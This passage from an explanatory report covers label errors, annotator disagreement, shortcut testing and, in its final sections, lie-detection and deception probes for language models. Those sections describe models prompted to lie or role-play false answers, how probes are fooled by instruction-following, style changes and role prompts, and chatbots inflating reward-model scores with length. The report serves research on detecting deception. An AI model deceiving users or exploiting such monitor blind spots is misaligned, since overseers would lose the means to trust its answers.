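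Tsipras and colleagues repeated this step with 10,000 photographs, but tried the official label and the top predictions of ten models, about 14 labels per photograph. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. A new group of workers then saw the most popular labels together and chose one for each object. They accepted far fewer labels, which suggests that the yes/no question had caused much of the confusion.

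More than a fifth of the photographs (2,156) showed objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was not the one named by the official label. For example, a photograph labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet) may mostly show a military uniform. Models still gave the official label for such photographs much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. They had probably learned that uniforms are common in ImageNet's pickelhaube photographs, which helps on the benchmark but has little to do with recognising helmets.

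Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, estimated how much models gain by learning which of several visible objects the official label tends to name. They collected new labels that accepted any object in the photograph. Most photographs of desktop computers also show a monitor and a keyboard, so a model that named one of the visible objects at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two strong models matched it 71% of the time. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half, so about half of the stronger models' gains on the old labels did not appear on the new ones.

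The old labels also made models look worse on photographs with several objects. Accuracy on these was more than ten points lower, but Tsipras and colleagues found that the gap almost disappeared when they counted naming any of the objects as correct.

### Errors in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a classifier to choose which ones to check:

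1. Get a classifier's probability for every class on each test example, without letting it train on that example.
2. Compare these probabilities with the given labels to estimate how often one class carries another's label, and so how many errors there are in total.
3. Flag that number of examples, starting with those for which the given label looks least likely compared with the best alternative.
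4. Show each flagged example to five workers, along with the given label and the classifier's alternative. Count it as an error if fewer than three workers choose the given label.

For the largest datasets, workers checked only a sample of the flagged examples. On average, they confirmed errors in about half of the examples they checked. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% across the ten datasets. It was 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 2.9% for IMDb film reviews, 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for QuickDraw (sketches).

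These are minimum figures, because the workers saw only flagged examples. Experts later reviewed a sample of ImageNet photographs, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They found a problem with 16% of the photographs that the classifier hadn't flagged, which raises the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. Most of these problem photographs had two valid labels. They made up 9.1% of the unflagged photographs, while the classifier's alternative was clearly right in only 3.2%.

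If a share e of the labels in a two-class test set is wrong at random, a classifier with a true accuracy of a will score a(1−e) + (1−a)e. When 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95% and one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 90.5%. Random errors lower the scores of good classifiers without changing their ranking. Systematic errors can change the ranking, because a classifier can learn them from the training labels and score higher by repeating them on the test set.

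Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and found that removing the label errors hardly changed the overall ranking. But on the photographs for which workers had agreed on a different label, the ranking almost reversed. NASNet, a large model, was first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, since a prediction that matches the old label of such a photograph can't also match the new one. Still, it shows that the larger models were better at reproducing the mistakes.

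Such photographs made up only 2.9% of the test data after Northcutt and colleagues set aside those with no agreed label. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50, a larger version of the same design, if the share rose to 9%. Label errors are therefore unlikely to change which model scores highest on a carefully made benchmark, but they could on a company's own, noisier data.

### How to measure disagreement

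The simplest measure of agreement is the share of examples to which two workers give the same label. It is misleading when one label is rare. If two workers each label 7% of posts as hate speech, choosing the posts at random, they will agree on 0.07² + 0.93², or 87%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, give the formula, in which pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance:

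κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 when two workers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If the two workers in the example agreed on 91.3% of posts, kappa would be only 0.33.

These numbers are realistic. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of social media posts about US elections, workers agreed 91% of the time on whether a post was hate speech, but the average kappa was 0.32. They agreed 68% of the time on whether a post was sensationalist, with a kappa of 0.23. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of workers, was lower for hate speech (0.18) than for sensationalism (0.21).

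### What majority vote discards

A low kappa doesn't show why workers disagree. Some may be careless, the post may be ambiguous, or people may differ about what is hateful. A majority vote hides the disagreement because it keeps only the winning label. Under Bielik Guard's 60% rule, a text that four out of seven raters found hateful got the same label as one that no rater found hateful.

With few raters, the majority label also depends on who happened to take part. If 40% of all workers would call a conversation unsafe, the majority of a random panel of five will do so about 32% of the time. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, note that most projects use only three to five raters per conversation. For part of their dataset, they had 123 people each rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, then dropped 19 raters for poor work. A developer can repeatedly draw small panels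 from the other 104 to measure how often the majority label changes.

### Why agreement is not a ceiling

A classifier can agree with workers more often than they agree with each other, though people often assume it can't. Suppose each worker would call a certain post hateful 80% of the time. Two workers then agree on it 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a classifier that always calls it hateful agrees with each worker 80% of the time. Training on many noisy labels can teach a classifier to always give the most common answer.

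Richie and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a model can agree with workers' labels more closely than the workers agree with each other. Two simulated workers labelled examples with some randomness, and a simple model was trained on 1,000 of their labels. Its F1 against the workers' labels averaged 0.67, compared with 0.58 for the workers against each other. The model lost this advantage when the workers' decisions depended heavily on information it didn't have. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that had scored higher than the agreement between workers.

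A classifier that scores above this supposed ceiling has matched the workers' usual answer, which may still be wrong. Averaging many workers' labels removes individual slips but keeps any mistake that most of them make.

### Written guidelines or the worker's own view

Two datasets can both have a label called "toxic" even though their workers answered different questions. One approach is to write a detailed definition and train workers to apply it whether or not they agree with it. Disagreement is then a sign that someone made a mistake or that the definition is unclear. The other approach is to ask workers for their own reaction, and then disagreement is part of the result. A filter that enforces a written policy needs the first kind of label, while a developer who wants to know how users will react to a chatbot needs the second. If the instructions are vague, each worker has to guess which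 question to answer.

The wording of the question can change the labels considerably. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked workers whether a tweet was offensive to them and whether anyone could find it offensive. For tweets in African American English, workers answered yes to the first question 26.9% of the time and to the second 42.5% of the time.

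Neither approach works perfectly. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked workers for their opinions in *Annotators with Attitudes*, partly because earlier research had found large disagreements even when workers had a definition. But workers don't always feel free to give their opinions. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers who give the answers they think the client wants, because clients can refuse to pay for unusual ones.

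How well workers know the subject can also affect their labels, though not always in the same direction. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both had been trained. Munir and colleagues describe a study of tweets from vulnerable groups in Chicago, in which community members labelled more posts as aggressive than students did.

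### The writer's dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues took tweets from two popular datasets, in which crowdworkers had labelled about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They used a tool to estimate, from word choice, how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset (r = 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35).

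They then trained a classifier on each dataset. The one trained on the smaller dataset was 94.3% accurate on tweets in African American English and 87.5% accurate on those in white-aligned English. But among tweets that workers had not labelled offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. These results imply that at most about 12% of the African American English tweets in the test data lacked the offensive label, so getting nearly half of them wrong hardly lowered the accuracy.

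The share of African American English tweets that workers thought could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when they saw the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the writer's likely race. This suggests that part of the correlation came from workers misjudging a dialect they didn't know well. But the new labels weren't necessarily more accurate, because some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

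### The worker's background

For *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (r = −0.51). Participants' race mattered less, with Black participants giving these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white participants 3.59. More conservative participants rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and posts in African American English as more offensive.

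Newer studies agree that workers' backgrounds matter but disagree on how. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, conservative workers were slightly more likely to label election posts as hate speech, and most links with demographics were small. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) looked at posts that sharply divided workers and found a link with the workers' ethnicity in all but one of its datasets.

*Who and What?*, by Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), may explain some of the conflict. They analysed four datasets of harmful language with a model that allowed for each worker's general strictness and each text's general offensiveness. In the two datasets that they analysed whole, most of the clear effects came from the text alone, such as the number of negative words in it. Workers' characteristics had clear effects only in combination, usually with a feature of the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful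 words raised older workers' ratings more than younger workers' ratings. The patterns differed between datasets, and when Maurer and colleagues split one dataset's workers into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

One of their findings resulted from which workers happened to label which texts. Texts with a lot of slang and misspellings had gone to more Hindu workers, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A classifier could learn from this that misspelled posts are harmless. Assigning texts to workers at random makes such coincidences less likely.

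For hate speech, labels from members of the group a post targets may deserve extra weight. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, three from members of the group and three from other people. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Where they disagreed, outsiders were more often the ones who saw harm, except in posts about Asian people, where members more often did. Existing moderation tools matched the members' labels 63.6% of the time on average.

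Group membership explains only part of the 27.5%. If 30% of people on each side found a post toxic, the majorities of two three-person panels, one from each side, would still disagree about a third of the time. But the two sides' ratings differed by more than chance would explain. The posts were machine-generated, and posts written by people might divide raters differently.

### What comparisons of chatbot answers teach

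Crowdworkers also help to train chatbots. They compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. Developers then train the chatbot to get high scores. A common version assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

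Suppose workers choose the longer answer 60% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough. A reward model whose only input is which answer is longer will fit the data best by scoring that answer 0.41 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The chatbot can then raise its score by writing more, even when a user would prefer a short answer. Adding headings and bullet points can also raise the score.

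The z-test for words also works for answer length, with an expected share of one half. If the longer answer wins 55% of 10,000 comparisons, z is 10, which is far too high to be due to chance. Longer answers may actually be better, though, so the developer should also measure the reward model's accuracy on pairs in which workers preferred the shorter answer. If accuracy is much lower on those pairs than on the others, the model relies too heavily on length.

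Reward models can also learn a bias about dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a program to translate them into African American Language (their term for the dialect). All 17 models they tested chose the better answer less often after translation. The drop averaged four percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

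The evidence that reward models score text lower because of the dialect itself is weaker. All 17 scored the original answers higher than the translated ones, but only six showed the same pattern on a second set of texts, in which people had written both versions. The program's translations can sound unnatural, which may account for much of the difference. Mire and colleagues scored the second set without any prompts, so that test isn't conclusive either.

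### Labels made with a language model's help

Many projects now have a model propose a label and a person check it. Munir and colleagues warn that this leads to anchoring, in which people accept a suggestion they wouldn't have come up with themselves. The ImageNet review by Northcutt and colleagues offers some evidence of this. Workers saw the official label and one alternative from a classifier, and could choose either one, "both" or "neither". They chose the alternative for 24.7% of the flagged photographs, while experts chose it for 17.7% of the same photographs. The experts answered "neither" for 10.6%, compared with 6.4% for the workers. The experts also had more time and could look things up, so anchoring may not be the only reason for the difference.

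Showing several suggested labels at once should reduce the influence of any single one. Beyer and colleagues showed up to eight per photograph. But they skipped about half of the photographs because all the models agreed with the official label, so any mistake the models shared with the official labels stayed in the data.

Workers who secretly use a language model cause a similar problem. A third or more may have done so on the summarisation task mentioned earlier. If several workers paste in answers from the same model, they will agree more often, and kappa will rise even though the labels are no better. High agreement is good evidence of quality only when the workers answered independently.

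### Which checks to do first

A developer should start by having experts relabel a random sample without seeing the old labels or the classifier's predictions. With 400 examples from each class, an estimated error rate of 10% for a class has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Examples that a classifier has flagged are useful for finding errors to correct, but they would probably overstate the error rate. In ImageNet, experts found problems with 41% of the flagged photographs and 16% of the rest. At least two experts should label each example, since the ImageNet experts at first agreed on only 77% of the photographs.

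The next step is to compare the workers' instructions with the policy that the classifier will enforce. The two may differ on profanity, reclaimed slurs, or posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. A filter trained to find offensive posts will flag many that a hate speech policy allows. The people who enforce the policy can label 50 or so borderline examples. Where most of them disagree with the dataset's label, the cause is probably a difference in definitions, which retraining on more of the same labels won't fix.

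Finally, the developer should calculate recall and the false positive rate separately against the labels of each group of workers. This requires a dataset that records who gave each label. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists several, including Measuring Hate Speech, which records workers' race, gender, age and political ideology, and CREHate, which has workers from five countries. Splitting each group in half at random and comparing the halves shows how much difference to expect from chance. If recall is 90% against one group's labels and 70% against another's, and the halves differ by only two or three points, someone has to decide whose judgement the filter should follow. The developer should also check the false positive rate for each dialect that users write in, because overall accuracy can hide large differences between dialects.

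## Testing whether the classifier relies on spurious features

A developer who has found suspicious words in the training data still has to test the classifier itself. The classifier may not use those words if other features were more useful in training, and it may rely on other patterns too slight for anyone reading the data to notice.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues tested whether a model trained on SNLI had learned the associations between single words and labels that their z-test had found in the dataset. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave the model one word at a time, leaving the rest of the sentence pair empty. The model's average probability for "entailment" was 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z ones. The gap was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. With another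 model trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the gap was only 2.2 points. The high-z words include ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", so the model trained on SNLI had probably learned some very slight associations. But the experiment doesn't show whether these associations ever change the model's answer when it is given a full sentence pair, as it would be in use.

Testing whether a classifier relies on a shortcut requires inputs on which the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers, and a held-out test split has few of them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the pairs in MultiNLI's training data in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Entailment was the right answer for 2,158 of these pairs and wrong for 261. A model that always answered "entailment" for such pairs would therefore get 261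 of the 392,702 training examples wrong, lowering its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Challenge sets

A challenge set consists of examples written so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues built one called HANS to test for three shortcuts that a natural language inference model might learn. They used it to test a BERT model they had trained on MultiNLI.

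| Shortcut: assume that a sentence entails... | Pair for which this is wrong | BERT's accuracy when the shortcut is right | BERT's accuracy when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The actor was paid by the judge" / "The actor paid the judge" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

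McCoy and colleagues used a program to generate the examples by filling in each of 30 templates 1,000 times. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model couldn't use plausibility to guess the answer. For example, "the actors paid the judges" is about as plausible as "the judges paid the actors".

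BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's test data. Splitting its HANS results by label shows that it answered "entailment" almost every time, although its average of about 55% over all of HANS looks like guessing. The metric for a challenge set is therefore accuracy on the examples where the shortcut fails, compared with accuracy on matched examples where it works.

Low accuracy could also mean the sentences are hard. Crowdworkers got 76% of a sample right, well below the 92% that another study found for MultiNLI, while three linguists got 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both labels (75% and 77%), so they weren't using BERT's rule. BERT itself didn't always follow the rule. It correctly rejected 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists", but none of the pairs that only swapped subject and object.

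Earlier work had found that BERT does well on grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blame the training data more than the model. BERT had the information it needed, but MultiNLI contained too few examples that required using it.

### Contrast sets

Writing a challenge set requires having a shortcut in mind, whereas a contrast set starts from ordinary test examples. An expert edits an example slightly, usually changing the correct label but keeping most of the wording and therefore most of the artifacts. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In one negative IMDb review, a film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience". In the edited version, which is positive, the film "creates a deep connection".

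The metric is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right, including the original. BERT scored 93.8% on the original film reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, with a consistency of 77.8%. These figures imply that BERT got exactly one version right in about 22% of the pairs and almost never got both wrong. Since the two versions have opposite labels, BERT gave both the same answer in those 22% of pairs and so didn't respond to the change that reversed the review's meaning.

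Consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, falls as sets get larger. A model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, has a consistency of 64% on pairs but only 41% on sets of four. Consistency is therefore only useful for comparing models on the same sets.

The edited examples may also be harder. Some of the researchers tested themselves on examples that others had edited. Their accuracy was 0.4 points lower on the edited film reviews than on the originals, while BERT's was 9.6 points lower. On Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, the researchers' scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so difficulty probably explains part of the model's drop.

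In one of the ten tasks, a model's mistakes can be linked to a pattern in the data. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". A parser, a program that works out such structure, had a consistency of only 17.3%. It seemed to decide mostly from the words before the phrase. *Competency Problems* later applied the z-test to combinations of verb and preposition in the training data. Many of the combinations that appear in the contrast set were strongly associated with one answer or close to the test's threshold.

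Most edits took one to three minutes, so editing 1,000 examples takes roughly 17 to 50 hours. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the edited set would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

### Functional tests

A functional test is a set of short examples that all check the same ability and have the same label. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 such tests for hate speech, developed from a review of earlier research and interviews with people from civil society groups. Some tests cover different kinds of hate, such as hate expressed with slurs or profanity, and others contain harmless sentences that use similar words. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), which used a multilingual version of the tests, gives the example of a filter that should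 flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza".

Each test is scored separately for accuracy, and the tests are most informative in pairs. Suppose a filter flags every hateful sentence that contains profanity and 90% of the harmless sentences that contain it. The filter scores 100% on the first test and 10% on the second, so it is detecting profanity. The Polish filter that flagged most of the posts that Wykop.pl's moderators had allowed may have had this problem. A pair of functional tests would have shown whether it was reacting to profanity or to some other difference between those posts and its training data.

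Another pair concerns counter speech, in which someone quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. A filter that relies on slurs will flag both the original remark and the reply. Röttger and colleagues found serious weaknesses in two commercial filters and in language models that were close to the best at the time.

The tests don't transfer automatically to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. A filter for a language that does have them needs its own tests for them. All the test sentences are also short and written for testing, so a HateCheck score doesn't estimate accuracy on real posts.

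### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy uses real examples. The developer divides them into groups by label and by a suspected spurious feature, calculates accuracy for each group, and reports the lowest. For a toxicity classifier, the feature might be whether a comment contains an identity term such as "gay" or "Muslim". Here is an invented example with 10,000 comments:

| Group | Comments | Correct | Accuracy |
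|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no identity term | 8,500 | 8,330 | 98% |
| Harmless, identity term | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Toxic, no identity term | 900 | 765 | 85% |
| Toxic, identity term | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,560 | 95.6% |

The worst-group accuracy is 60%, for harmless comments with an identity term. This group makes up only 3% of all comments but accounts for 120 of the 290 false alarms. The pattern across groups matters as much as the minimum because it suggests why the classifier fails. The identity term makes the classifier more accurate on toxic comments and less accurate on harmless ones, as one would expect if it treats the term as a sign of toxicity. If accuracy were 60% in both groups with identity terms, a better explanation would be that such comments are hard to classify.

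The same thing happened in real data with one of the hate speech classifiers described earlier. It had high accuracy on tweets in African American English despite a high false positive rate in that dialect.

The lowest group accuracy is unreliable when groups are small. An accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points with 300 comments and about 17.5 points with 30. Testing many groups makes this worse, because the lowest score is probably low partly by chance. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 groups of 50 comments, its lowest measured accuracy will typically be a little over 80%. The developer can check whether a low score is due to chance by collecting more examples from that group and measuring again.

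### Do old failures apply to new models?

The scores for HANS and the contrast sets come from models released in 2020 or earlier. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) objects to using such results as evidence about newer models. One of its main examples is a 2017 study that added distracting text to passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. The best model in the study had an F1 score of 81 on ordinary passages and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019, a model called XLNet scored 89 and 69, but later papers kept citing the 2017 study as evidence about current systems.

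Bowman also looked at ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None of them covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. The failures reported in a literature review will therefore tend to come from older models than the successes do.

Bowman separately criticizes test sets made only of examples that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero on them by construction, and similar models will score badly too, however good they are. HANS and the contrast sets avoid this problem because their examples weren't selected by whether a model failed.

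The objection is right that language models have improved enormously since BERT, and a developer shouldn't use BERT's 16% as a forecast for a current model. But a better model doesn't necessarily remove the cause of the failure. BERT had the grammatical information it needed for HANS, but its training examples didn't show how to use it. On SQuAD, the gap between ordinary passages and the harder altered ones shrank from 42 points to 23 with BERT, but only to 20 with XLNet. A developer who trains a small classifier on a narrow dataset today can have the same problem, however capable the underlying model is. Researchers have recently trained lie detection probes on simple datasets using the activations of much newer models, so these probes offer a way to check.

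### Lie detectors and role-play

A lie detection probe uses a language model's activations to estimate whether the model's answer is honest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

Three models each answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who would get the question wrong, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from the Harry Potter books. This produced 8,916 answers. In the role of a Ptolemaic astronomer, for instance, a model had to say whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year. The first author checked that all three models gave the true answer as an assistant and the false one in the role.

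von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the role requires it. One could reasonably object that a model playing a flat-earther on request isn't lying. They chose the definition because a false answer can mislead a user whatever the reason for it. A low score on this dataset may therefore mean that a probe follows the character's beliefs, which is a failure only for someone who wants to catch false statements.

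Most of the earlier probes did well at first. On Llama, seven of the nine versions had an AUC above 0.6, and six of those were between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the true answers followed the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and all the false ones followed a prompt that assigned a role, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. von Klinski and colleagues therefore inserted both answers after the same role-play prompt, so that only the answers differed. With this prompt, the AUC of a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it rated a random false answer as more truthful than a random true one about two thirds of the time.

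Inserting an answer that the model wouldn't have given in that role might by itself lower a probe's score. To check, they also inserted both answers after the helpful-assistant prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.99, so the inserted text was not the main problem.

They suspected three other features that usually go together with truth in training data. For each, they built a test set in which the feature pointed to the false answer:

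- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds in which most of the answers are wrong, it is more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
- **Instruction compliance.** The model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

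The table gives AUCs on Llama for five of the earlier probes, described by their training data, and for a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues.

| Probe's training data | Role-play, separate prompts | Role-play, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
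| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" or "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed on at least one of the three sets on Llama. All but one did far worse than chance on compliance, where an AUC of 0.03 means the probe almost always ranked the obedient false answer as more truthful. The remaining probe had an AUC of 0.00 on persona belief.

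The results also bear on Bowman's objection. Mean AUC under the shared prompt, across all nine versions of the earlier probes, was 0.64 on Llama 3.3, 0.58 on Gemma 3 and 0.59 on Gemma 4, the newest of the three. The models differ in size as well as age, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age, but there is no sign that using a newer model fixes a probe trained on the same narrow data.

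### Training a probe to ignore obedience

The new probe uses logistic regression, the same simple method as most of the earlier ones, and much of the same data: true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. The important addition is a set of questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the model might be told to answer "No" to every question and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contains both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. In these examples the false reply follows the instruction and is also by far the more likely one, so a probe can't classify all the training data correctly by relying on either obedience or likelihood.

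Adding the questions raised the probe's AUC on the compliance set from 0.11 to 1.00. The AUC was still 1.00 when von Klinski and colleagues left out the chemical symbols to check that the extra topic wasn't responsible.

Perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood sets are not surprising, since the probe was trained to separate truth from those features. Role-play is a better test because the training data contains none. Under the shared prompt, the new probe scored 0.98 on Llama, 0.90 on Gemma 3 and 0.99 on Gemma 4. It did worst with fictional characters. For the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3, AUC was only 0.69, perhaps because the model was trained on so much text about that world that the fictional facts are mixed up with real ones. The earlier probe, trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt, did better on Gemma 3, scoring 0.93.

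### Deception probes and changes of style

A probe can also make errors because of how an answer is written. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained deception probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The training data were plain answers to factual questions, which the model gave after being told to answer honestly or falsely. On new answers of the same kind, the probes had AUCs of at least 0.998.

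Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, including pirate speech, slang and sarcasm. The probes' average AUC fell to 0.65 for the smallest model, 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.61 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the largest. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overrides the superficial cues the probes had learned.

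Adding answers in four of the styles to the training data seemed to solve the problem. On the four styles left out of training, average AUC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that the probes had failed because their training data was too narrow, and that model size was not a fundamental obstacle.

The figures for the largest model support a weaker conclusion. The original probe used activations from layer 27 and averaged 0.49 on the four left-out styles. For the later experiment, Kumar selected the layer again and chose layer 34. A probe on that layer with no style training already averaged 0.92, so the added styles account for only the last 0.06 of the improvement. Varied data may have helped in choosing the better layer, but a developer should compare layers on several styles before concluding that a probe needs new training data.

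These probes also appear to detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had given the right answer despite being told to lie, and the probes scored almost the same on these as on real lies (0.998 to 1.000). Kumar thinks detecting the instruction could still be useful for monitoring a model's intent. Training on more styles makes a probe better at ignoring style, but doesn't make it a detector of false answers. The shared-prompt control from the role-play study would help to show whether a probe detects the instruction or the false answer.

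### One probe or several

Perhaps no single probe can detect every kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on simple facts that followed an honest or a dishonest instruction. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the wording of these instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and the choice of facts for 2.5%.

They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. A standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689 on ten test datasets. The best single probe, which they chose using separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave an average of 0.797.

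The last figure overstates how well the best probe would do on new data, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. To check how much luck mattered, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The same probe scored highest on both halves 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes were mostly real. Choosing a probe this way still requires labelled examples of the deception in question.

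They also tested whether knowing only the type of deception is enough to choose a probe. On artificial datasets for the 16 types, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 types and ranked in the top three for eight, compared with three expected by chance. This is some evidence for choosing a probe in advance, but several of these datasets were easy for many probes, which suggests the probes partly detect something common to many types.

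The case for separate probes also depends on why the standard one fails. The standard probe had an AUC of 0.374, worse than chance, on a dataset in which the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew. In one example, the model was prompted to protect Boeing's reputation, and the probe flagged its truthful answer about software problems with the 737 MAX. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when a role calls for lying. That would be the compliance shortcut found by von Klinski and colleagues, who fixed it by changing the training data of a single probe. Nobody seems to have compared this fix with separate probes on the same datasets. It makes sense to remove known shortcuts before training separate probes, because a specialised probe can have them too.

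### Adding counterfactual examples to the training data

A counterfactual example is a copy of a text with a local edit that changes its label. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, made such examples automatically for simple sentiment classifiers. The word "free" often appeared in negative reviews of Kindle books, such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". Their program replaced "boring" with "interesting" and changed the label to positive, so that "free" occurred with both labels.

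A program generated new training examples by replacing words in reviews with antonyms from a dictionary. It chose which words to replace by looking for pairs of reviews that had opposite labels but were almost the same apart from one important word. A classifier trained on only the original reviews lost 10 to 37 percentage points of accuracy on reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning. Adding the generated examples to the training data raised accuracy on the edited reviews by 12 to 25 points.

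This shows that the method helps with contrast sets, but the training and test examples contained similar changes. The classifier may not do better on other data, where the crowd-edited SNLI examples described earlier brought no gain.

In a more revealing experiment, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples generated from HANS's templates to MultiNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed about the same. To find out whether BERT had just memorised the templates, they repeated the experiment, each time leaving a few templates out of the training data and testing on those.

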